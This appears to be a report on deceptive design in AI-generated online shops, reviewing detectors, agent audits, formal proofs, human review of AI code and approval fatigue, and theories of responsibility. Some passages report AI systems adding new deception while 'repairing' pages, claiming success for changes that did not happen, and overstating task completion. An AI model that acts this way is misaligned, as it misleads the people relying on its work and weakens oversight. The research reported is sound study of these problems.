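| "Accept" and "Decline" are equally prominent | Compare the buttons' size, contrast and position | Two matching buttons with confusing labels |
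| Cancelling takes no more steps than joining | Count the clicks and required fields on both routes | A short route that starts in an unlikely menu |
| Every pop-up has a way out | Open it and try to leave | A window that returns ten seconds later |
| A sale ends when the countdown does | Return after the deadline | A sale that ends on time and restarts the next day |

For the shoe shop's sign-up window, the third test could go like this:

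1. Put a pair of shoes in the cart.
2. Wait for the membership window to open.
3. Click "Close" or "No thanks", or press Escape.
4. Check that the window has gone and the shoes are still in the cart.
5. Check that the customer can go on to pay.

The shop owner's window would fail at step 3. A members-only wholesaler's window would fail too and would need an exception.

Pandey's program combines rules like these with a model that looks for pressuring language. In a test on 2,100 web pages, half of them deceptive, it caught 88% of the deceptive pages (its recall), and 91% of its warnings were right (its precision). Many of the false alarms were ordinary cookie banners and pushy but harmless pop-ups. The program also missed deception that appeared only after several clicks.

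### Models that read the page

Guilt-tripping sentences are hard to catch with a fixed rule because a shop can phrase them in many ways, but a model can learn to recognise them from examples. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* describes a small model that checks a page's code and screenshots for 19 kinds of fault, including five deceptive patterns.

To get enough examples, the team had language models rebuild real web pages without harmful patterns. A much larger model then added some, such as a link reading "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price". The team trained the small model on 9,251 of these pages and tested it on another 500.

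Before training, the model caught 30% of the planted faults, and 44% of its warnings were right. Training raised those figures to 76% and 94%. On a score that combines the two, it reached 100% for trick questions and 97% for both guilt-tripping and hidden costs, but only 55% for misdirection, such as a bright "Subscribe" button beside a barely visible "No thanks". Misdirection is harder to spot because the model has to compare two buttons, whereas it can recognise guilt-tripping from a single sentence. This weakness matters because the patterns that Chen and colleagues found most often in generated shop components were also visual.

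The test was probably easier than checking real pages would be. The larger model checked the faults it had planted, and the team dropped any the model couldn't confirm after three attempts, so the test may have excluded the subtlest faults. No human checked the labels. The team also left out faults that appear only when someone uses the page, such as a window that opens once the cart is full.

In *DeceptiLens*, Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o real screenshots, told it which deceptive pattern to look for in each, and supplied relevant passages from two research papers. Fourteen researchers who had published on deceptive design judged the same screenshots, with three assigned to each.

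All three experts agreed on 72% of the screens. On those, GPT-4o caught every deceptive design, and 86% of its warnings were right. These figures look good partly because most of the screens were deceptive. The published percentages imply that only 15 of the 53 screens the experts agreed on were clean, and that GPT-4o wrongly flagged six of them. Where the experts disagreed, it seems to have flagged seven of the eight screens that the majority considered clean. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an honest shop would have good reason to worry about being wrongly flagged.

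Several experts said that a screenshot often doesn't show whether a design is harmful. A countdown looks the same whether or not the sale really ends, and one expert objected that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful". A better model wouldn't solve this problem, because the necessary information isn't in the screenshot.

### Agents that use the site

An agent can find out what happens after a click. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) sent an agent running GPT-5 to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californians have a legal right to ask these companies what data they hold about them. The agent had to find out how to make a request, work through any form without submitting it, and report which of eight deceptive patterns it encountered.

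The researchers examined 100 of the sites themselves and compared their findings with the agent's. The table gives the results for some of the patterns when the agent used the best of four prompts.

| Pattern | Real cases caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Something more eye-catching competes with the option the user needs | 100% | 84% |
| Unnecessary steps | 91% | 95% |
| Barriers, such as excessive demands for identification | 86% | 91% |
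| Instructions scattered over many pages | 73% | 62% |
| Hidden information | 41% | 85% |
| All eight patterns | 74% | 88% |

Overall, the figures imply that the agent raised a false alarm in about 6% of cases where a pattern was absent. It did well when the evidence was on one screen, and it had no trouble judging visual prominence, which the small model failed to do. It did worst when it had to notice that information was missing or hard to find. A missing privacy notice on a sign-up form could be similarly hard to detect, although a form has much less to search than a whole website.

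The agent's performance depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told it to act as an auditor, it caught more patterns than with a plain prompt, but only half its warnings were right. Adding worked examples raised that share to 80%, and having it reason through each case step by step brought it to 88%. Some of the examples came from the 100 test sites, so the agent might do worse on unfamiliar sites.

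The agent completed 81% of the procedures, at an average cost of about $0.52 per site. Many of the failures came from browser crashes, timeouts and security checks meant to block bots. An app builder could avoid the security checks by testing a shop on its own servers before publication. Checking each shop once before it goes online would cost very little, but running the agent after every small edit would add up.

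Sun and colleagues recommend that agents screen sites and people judge the borderline cases. People also find those cases hard. When two of the researchers first labelled 20 sites separately, their agreement was 52% on a scale where 0% is the level expected by chance. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 74% on the next 20.

Regulators need to know whether a design breaks the law, which agreement among researchers doesn't establish. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) reports interviews with people who do regulatory work, and its title quotes one of them. The experts in the GPT-4o study similarly complained that the model's explanations used researchers' terms and gave no legal arguments. A warning from any of these tools is therefore a reason to look at a page, but a regulator would still have to show which law the page breaks.

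### Why most warnings can be false

A checker's warnings become less reliable as the pages it checks get better. Suppose a checker catches 80% of bad components and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. These figures are invented, but they are in the range of the studies above. The share of its warnings that are right is:

```
caught × bad / (caught × bad + wrongly flagged × good)
```

If 55.8% of components are bad, as in Chen and colleagues' larger audit, this gives 0.8 × 0.558 / (0.8 × 0.558 + 0.1 × 0.442), or about 91%. Now suppose the model's developer improves its defaults and removes nine-tenths of the harmful patterns, leaving 5.6%. This is what the same checker would do with 1,000 components in each case:

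| | 55.8% bad | 5.6% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad components | 558 | 56 |
| Bad components caught | 446 | 45 |
| Good components wrongly flagged | 44 | 94 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 91% | 32% |

The checker is as accurate as before, but now two out of three warnings are false. Pandey's program has the same problem. It did well on a set of pages that was half deceptive, but if 5.6% of the pages had been deceptive, only about 37% of its warnings would have been right.

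False alarms also add up within a single shop. If an honest owner's shop has 15 components, all good, and the checker's mistakes are unrelated, the owner has a 79% chance of getting at least one false warning. A release gate that blocked every flagged shop would stop most honest owners, who would soon learn to override it. For 90% of warnings to be right when 5.6% of components are bad, the checker could wrongly flag only about one in 190 good components.

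An app builder can do better by checking each kind of component differently. In Chen and colleagues' audit, deal banners were deceptive far more often than search panels, so a warning about a banner is much more likely to be right. The app builder could also run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If 5.6% of components are bad and the second checker is as accurate as the first, the share of correct warnings would rise from 32% to 79%. But the two checks together would catch only 64% of the bad components. The improvement also depends on the checkers making different mistakes, and two copies of one model might well flag the same harmless cookie banner.

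### Repairing the page automatically

A tool could also rewrite a bad page instead of just reporting it. Chen and colleagues cite a 45% success rate for GPT-4o, but that figure comes from the weaker of two prompts that Schäfer and colleagues tried.

The team built 26 web pages and page elements, 22 of them deceptive and four fair. With the short prompt, they told GPT-4o only to make each one less manipulative, then gave it back its own result and asked again, for ten rounds. They ran this process five times for each design. They then wrote a longer prompt with 12 rules aimed at the mistakes they had seen. Both prompts worked best after three rounds, with these results for the deceptive designs:

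| Result after three rounds | Short prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Page broken or seriously worse | 16% | 3% |

In the remaining cases, the page stayed about as manipulative as before or got slightly worse.

Some of the repairs introduced new deception. GPT-4o would remove the guilt-tripping words from a button but then grey the button out, so it looked disabled. It reversed the meaning of a trick question, so that customers would choose the opposite of what they wanted. It also added a promise that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, which the original page didn't say. If a shop published that promise and didn't keep it, the repaired page could do more harm than the original.

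Redesigning also made some fair pages worse. With the short prompt, fewer than half were as good as the originals afterwards, while with the longer prompt only one got worse. An app builder would therefore be wise to repair only the pages a checker has flagged, and to retest each one afterwards.

The longer prompt's 72% is probably too high, because the team wrote the prompt's rules after seeing what went wrong on the same pages, and a single researcher rated the results. The designs tested mostly involved wording and appearance. The team left out patterns such as forced registration, which a tool in the customer's browser often can't remove. An app builder could remove them because it controls the rest of the shop's code, but this study doesn't show how often a model would succeed.

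### How security scanning compares

Security scanners raise plenty of false alarms too, as the audit of live vibe-coded applications showed.

A security checker can often confirm its own finding, for instance by requesting an online shop's customer list as a stranger would. But to find out whether a green button manipulates people, the shop would have to show different versions to many customers and compare their choices. Someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

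Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, which resemble deceptive design more closely than many other security flaws do. These bugs break the unstated rules of how a program should behave, but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login check that admits strangers and blocks customers can run without any error. A missing close button goes unnoticed for the same reason. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. A plain request to look for broken expectations may therefore be a good place for app builders to start, though it is unknown whether this works as well for interfaces.

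### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification can rule out a fault by mathematical proof, whereas a scanner that finds nothing may have missed something. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many programs share.

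The proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds for any input under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system.

Claude could do this for so many libraries partly because the exact statements to prove were easy to get. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to try to make it crash. The project automatically converted these tests into formal statements, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs in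 the process.

Nobody has to read the whole proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the model "hallucinates" while writing it. This makes a proof much more trustworthy than a model's opinion that the code looks fine.

But the program checks only the statement it receives. An online shop that logs in anyone who enters a customer's email address could be proved never to crash and still expose every account. To rule out that fault, somebody would have to give the program the statement that nobody can enter an account without the right password.

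The membership window would need its own statement, perhaps like this:

```
Whenever the window is open, the customer can do something
that closes it, leaves the cart unchanged
and does not make them a member.
```

A program could satisfy this with a close button one pixel wide, so the statement also needs a minimum button size. It needs another condition to stop the window from reopening immediately. Each condition is precise enough to prove, and together they would rule out the trap in the shop owner's page.

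The claim "this page is not manipulative" is different because it depends on what customers notice, believe and feel pressured to do. No exact definition covers all of that, and the experts who judged the screenshots couldn't agree on the examples. Some of the facts also lie outside the code. A proof could show that the page displays the stock number in the shop's database, but not that this matches the number of boxes in the stockroom.

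A formal statement can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model added the assumption that x was a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the false claim became provable.

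The same thing could happen to the shop, because "Every close button closes its window" is true of a page with no close buttons. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for expert help, but anyone can check the algebra.

### Whether a model can catch its own mistakes

An app builder might use the same model to write the shop's page and to check it. If the model left out the close button because the request never mentioned an exit, it may also fail to check for one later. But the checking prompt can name the fault, and looking for a missing close button when told to is easier than including one unprompted.

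The research on planted faults supports both points. When asked to add a fault to a page, the large model often made an invisible change and reported success. When the team then showed it the page before and after the change and asked whether the fault was visible, it rejected many of its own failures. There were no human labels to compare with its answers, so nobody knows how many failures it wrongly accepted.

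Sun and colleagues also found that asking a specific question about the result revealed more than a general report of success. Their agent's software reported completing 95% of the procedures on the 100 test sites. When the researchers required the agent to name any problem it had met from a list of six, and to give evidence, the figure fell to 87%.

Repeated requests for repairs help less. GPT-4o had access to all its earlier attempts when it repaired the deceptive pages, but it made no real progress after the third round. On whole pages, later rounds made the results much worse, even with the longer prompt.

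A second model used as a checker also misses many problems. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), a model checked the pages an AI agent visited for deceptive patterns. It correctly identified a pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks, but was right on only 32% to 71% of the individual steps, depending on the agent's model. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in formal statements written by other AI models.

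These results show that AI checkers make mistakes, but not whether a model misses more faults in its own pages than in other models' pages. Testing that would require several models to write pages and each model to check all of them, which none of these studies did. Several of the studies also used GPT-4o or GPT-5, and current models may well be better at checking.

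## Whether people catch what the assistant gets wrong

When an automated check of a page is inconclusive, a person has to judge the page, and in a small online shop that person is the owner. Holding the owner responsible for the page protects customers only if the owner can find the faults and takes the time to look. Otherwise customers still can't close the membership window, even though they know who is to blame for it.

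Supporters of the rule point out that programmers have always had to check their own work. Sceptics reply that people trust an assistant's code too readily and now have far more of it to read. Most of the evidence comes from professional developers and students, and it concerns security rather than deceptive design. A shop owner who can't read code would probably do worse on security than those developers and students did.

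### Coding with and without an assistant

In an early experiment, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI coding model of the time, while another 14 worked without one. Most participants were university students, and all could search the web. This table shows the share of answers that were secure, including some that didn't fully work.

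| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. On the database task, 36% of them wrote code that a visitor could attack by typing in a database command, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on every task, people with the assistant were more confident on average that their answer was secure. One participant, unsure about the rules for a cryptographic key, decided, "I'll trust my AI for now". On the folder task, those who had written insecure code trusted the assistant much more than those who had written secure code.

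The comparison group was so small that each person accounted for seven percentage points of its result. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

Later experiments with newer assistants did not find the same harm. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build a small website where people could register, log in and save links. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. The working websites averaged 1.81 out of 5 for security without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but these differences were not statistically significant.

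Gemini seemed to help most with storing passwords. About 40% of the websites built without AI stored them insecurely, compared with 19% of those built with it. But roughly three-quarters or more of the websites in each group were open to cross-site scripting. Developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat safer code, while those with security experience scored no better than the rest.

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The harder task was to let an app read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. On that task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew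 the researchers would assess security. Developers acknowledged that their code was insecure in only 11 cases.

These experiments all used assistants that are now out of date. They give little reason to think that an assistant makes people's code less secure, but more reason to doubt that people notice flaws, whoever wrote the code. That is a problem for any rule that relies on the person releasing the code to catch them.

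### A company that doubled its output

Larger companies usually have a second person review the code, a safeguard that a one-person shop lacks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to code review at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within 12 months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the code goes into the product.

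The team studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output doubled in the tenth month after the order.

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
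| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Because there were more pull requests and a smaller share of them were reviewed, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

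Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-written code more casually than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. More likely, reviewers ran out of time. The company coped by sending more of the work to automated review and, later, automatic approval.

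By the company's own measures, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and developers didn't seem to follow their AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though He and colleagues warn that many defects don't lead to reverts and that reverts are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

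Reverts would be even less useful for detecting deceptive design. A company undoes a change when someone notices a problem and wants it gone. If one of these changes had added a membership window with no close button, the product would have kept running and sign-ups might have risen. The team would have had no obvious reason to undo the change, and might have copied the window to other pages. A customer list could also stay exposed for months, until an outsider found it.

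This was one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may not see the same gains. They could still have the same trouble with review if their output grows faster than their staff.

### How closely developers look

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in public GitHub projects received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing. When people do review AI-generated code, though, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations from public GitHub projects, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

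Reviewers may also relax with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest to their latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during those months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

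The agents may have improved, which would make approving more of their code sensible. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Developers' accounts of their own habits are weaker evidence of whether they catch mistakes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of 239 practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones, but they described checking both in largely similar ways. An eye-tracking study cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

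When an agent can run commands, people need to check those commands as well as the finished code. While building the shop, for example, an agent might ask permission to change who can read the customer table. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

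Companies that sell coding or security tools publish some of the most striking figures, and they have an interest in how people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act, and argues for replacing most of those requests with Anthropic's own automatic check. Nearly all of the requests may have been harmless, so the 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness. It's more telling that 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

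Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* that a third of security chiefs still rely on manual review before launch. The article is linked to Salt Security, a security vendor, and the figure doesn't measure how thorough those reviews are.

Users who approve fewer actions individually aren't always paying less attention. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and they grant it more freedom as they gain experience. But Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command, which could be a better use of their time if they can recognize a problem.

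### Why a trap is harder to spot than a bug

A developer usually finds a bug because something fails. The page crashes, or a test expects a total of €80 and gets €90. The membership window passes such tests because it opens when it should and records each new member correctly.

Code review has a similar weakness. A reviewer typically sees the lines that a change adds or removes, and those lines may all be fine even when something is missing, such as a close button. Even the professionals in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues had trouble with omissions. In the simpler task, they had to set up an encrypted connection to a server. All of them left out the step that confirms it is the intended server, and the code worked without it.

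When the researchers added a request for a security review to the end of the saved conversations, Copilot fixed poor settings more often than it added missing steps. It corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated form of encryption, but added the missing server check in only 42% of cases. On the Gmail task, it did not mention three other missing protections.

The sales figures can make a trap look like an improvement. Suppose the page gets 40 new members in a week without the window and 70 in a week with it. The owner sees 30 extra members but not how many of them only wanted to buy shoes. The membership figure also leaves out customers who gave up and left. When the problem is a bug, the owner's and customer's interests usually align, since both want the checkout to work.

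The person checking the page may also test the wrong thing. An owner who tests sign-up by typing in a name and joining will find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only when someone tries to refuse. Most participants in the study by Krauß and colleagues were satisfied with pages that contained deceptive designs.

Still, the owner doesn't need to read any code to try leaving the window, so they need a reminder to try it more than they need training. A tool could show that reminder as a warning.

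### Whether warnings make people look

The largest experiment on such warnings suggests that people ignore most of them. Anthropic ran it with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

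Repetition seems to have made the testers worse at blocking dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The 13.6% figure may be too low for real work, because the testers weren't using their own code and had little to lose. But the decline fits older research, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them.

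Asking people for approval less often can let through more actions that go too far. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. It compared approving each action, having a model review the actions, and writing rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer of the actions that went too far than the other two methods did. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

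People miss mistakes partly because many approval requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request left out information they needed. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Some tools ask only whether to allow an action, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says leaves the user "essentially guessing".

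People push back much more when they can understand what they're approving. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of the plan rejections were probably about taste or a misunderstood request, so they don't show that people would spot a dangerous plan.

For the shop, this favours one specific warning at publication over dozens while the assistant works. "Customers who don't want to join can't close this window" describes the fault, while "Check this page for deceptive design" would mean little to most owners. A button beside the warning could open the page at that point so the owner can try to close the window.

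*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI labs require researchers to explain selected pieces of work to an independent auditor without AI help, and stop work on any piece they can't explain. An app builder could also use a less strict version. Before a page goes live, it could ask the owner to show how a customer leaves the window. It would have to save this for the riskiest components, or owners would soon rush through it as they do with other requests.

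Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. This supports holding someone responsible for a release. But the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment knew their code would be judged on security and still missed the flaws, so accountability can't replace knowing what to look for.

None of these experiments tested a checklist or a warning about deceptive design. A warning about a dangerous command protects the person who reads it, but an owner who followed a warning about the membership window would give up sign-ups for the sake of customers. Some owners would understand the warning and publish the page anyway. A useful experiment would therefore have to count how many owners fix the page, and include owners who would lose sales by fixing it.

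## Which party is able to check which harm

Better defaults, automated checkers and human review each miss some harmful patterns, but they don't all miss the same ones. For example, a program can test whether a membership window closes, but it can't check how many shoes are in a stockroom. It therefore makes sense to decide who should check for each fault, rather than have one party check for everything.

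Lawyers and philosophers faced similar problems long before AI wrote code. Three of their theories are especially useful here, although they sometimes differ on who should be held responsible.

### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) explain that an efficient rule minimizes the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. This usually means making the cheapest cost avoider pay for accidents, which gives it a reason to prevent them. If nobody knows which party that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily get the cheapest cost avoider to act.

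This theory suggests that the app builder should check for the missing close button. If 10,000 shop owners each spent a minute trying to leave their own membership window, they would spend about 167 hours in total, whereas the app builder could write one automated test and run it on every shop. If the model developer could fix the fault with even less effort, the app builder could press it to do so or switch to another model. Losing the app builder would matter much more to the developer than losing one shop owner.

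*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish version of an article on liability without fault, proposes that a court ask which party was better placed to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it, and to act on the result. The court wouldn't have to calculate for itself whether a precaution was worth its cost. For example, an employer may know that workers sometimes misuse a machine, and can buy one that is harder to misuse, so the employer may be the right party to hold liable even when a worker was careless. An app builder similarly knows that many novices will publish a page without testing it.

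In *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods*, Sharkey (2020) applies the theory to products that other companies sell through Amazon. Amazon can remove dangerous products and pressure their suppliers, and it says its automated tools blocked three billion items in 2018. But its contracts require sellers to cover its losses from claims, much as app builders' terms leave responsibility with the shop. By 2020, American courts had reached conflicting decisions on Amazon's liability.

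The argument is stronger for an app builder in one respect, because its assistant wrote the faulty page, whereas Amazon didn't make the products. But a company that can remove something harmful won't necessarily check for it effectively. Sharkey cites a newspaper investigation in which at least 130 items with the same violations reappeared on Amazon within two weeks of the first removals.

### The problem of many hands

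When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (2014, first published in 1980) rejects both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. Thompson holds a person responsible if they helped cause the outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

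Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that executives can be at fault for a mistake they didn't know about if they should have known that kind of mistake was likely, for instance because their staff were under pressure to work fast. By that standard, an app builder that didn't know about one particular shop's window can still be at fault if it should have expected such windows and taken reasonable precautions.

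Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for everybody, and nobody would be responsible. A model developer therefore can't excuse a harmful default by pointing out that competing models have it too.

Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people to watch for faults in how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they fail, it is clear who is to blame. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is difficult because much of that knowledge comes from working inside it. An outside auditor might not know how an app builder's assistant chooses components, and the engineer who does know depends on the company for a salary.

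### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash and protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off pumps that should have stayed on. Their actions made the accident worse, but early news reports focused on human error and gave much less attention to the control room's design.

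A shop owner who clicks "publish anyway" could end up in the same position. Even if the warning was too technical to understand, the app builder can claim that its scanner worked and the owner ignored the warning. Elish describes a similar problem with aircraft autopilots, which count as working correctly if they give the pilot a specified amount of time to take over.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got the blame, partly because the technician had no way of seeing the fault. An owner whose login page seems to work normally but never checks the password is in the same position, while an owner who never tried to close the membership window had more opportunity to notice the problem.

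### Where the theories conflict

For a single shop, the owner can probably test the window at the lowest cost, since the test takes only a phone and a minute. Calabresi's approach could then put the cost of the harm on the owner, the person Elish worries about. When the fault comes from a shared tool, a court or regulator should consider all the shops that use the same app builder, and the owner is then no longer the one who can test at the lowest cost.

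Under Calabresi's approach, a company can also have to pay for a fault that no reasonable test would have found, whereas Thompson would blame only people who knew or should have known about it. Both can be right, because an app builder could refund customers without anyone concluding that its engineers were careless.

Thompson's overseers cost money too, and Calabresi and Melamed include the cost of prevention in the total that should be kept low. A large app builder can afford to have someone oversee its publishing checks, but for a small shop, an overseer might cost more than the harm prevented. Calabresi and Melamed accept that a society may care about who ends up richer or poorer as well as about efficiency.

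### Four tests for giving someone a duty

Together, the theories suggest four tests for deciding whether a party should have to check for a fault:

- Knowledge: it can find out whether the fault is there.
- Power: it can fix the page or stop its release.
- Incentives: it doesn't profit from the fault.
- Cost: it can do the check cheaply, compared with the harm and with what others would have to spend.

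The first two tests come from Calabresi and Hirschoff's focus on who can judge a risk and act on it, and they also match Thompson's conditions for blame. The incentive test comes from Thompson's requirement that overseers be independent, and the cost test comes from Calabresi and Melamed. Elish's examples show why it is unfair to blame someone who lacks the knowledge or power to prevent a failure.

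The choice of who should check for a harm should usually depend first on who has the knowledge and power to do it, because incentives and costs are easier to change. A fine can make a harmful design unprofitable, and better software can make testing cheaper, but neither would let a website's host check how many shoes a shop has in stock.

For the missing close button, the tests give these results:

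| Party | Knowledge | Power | Incentives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can measure how often the fault occurs, but rarely sees the finished shop | Can change the default | May lose customers who want more sign-ups | Low per page |
| App builder | Can see the window and what opens it | Can stop publication | Wants quick publication, but doesn't receive the membership fees | Low, since one test serves every shop |
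| Shop owner | Can try the window, if they think of it | Can refuse to publish | Gains members from the trap | A minute per shop |
| Regulator | May learn of it only from a complaint | Can order a change, often slowly | Gains nothing from the trap | High per shop |

The app builder is best able to check for harmful design patterns overall. The model developer's job is to test thousands of generated pages and reduce the number that contain these patterns. It should answer for a high failure rate even if it never sees the particular shop that uses a page.

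### Four faults in one shop

Suppose the shoe shop has a deal banner, a membership sign-up, a cancellation page and a customer database, all made with an app builder. The assignments below are original analysis based on the four tests and don't describe current law.

The deal banner shows "3 left in stock". Only the shop knows whether this is true, so the owner has to check it first. The app builder can see whether the number comes from the shop's stock records or is written into the page. If it is written in, the banner will still show 3 after the shoes have sold out, so the app builder should ask the owner to connect the number to the records or remove it. The shop should answer for a false number, but the app builder should too if its assistant made up the number without telling the owner.

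The sign-up window has no close button, which the app builder can find in the code. The window may also open only after a delay. In the larger audit by Chen and colleagues, one model described a component that would appear "after browsing the site for a set time", which a quick look at the page would miss. The app builder can find the timer in the code and run the test after the window opens. The owner should then try leaving the window too, but shouldn't be the only one to check, because the window may bring in paying members.

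The cancellation page needs the same kind of test. The most extreme examples in Chen and colleagues' audit let members pause their membership but not cancel it. A program can follow every route through such a page and check whether any of them ends the membership. The owner has even less reason to look for this fault, since each member who can't cancel pays for another month.

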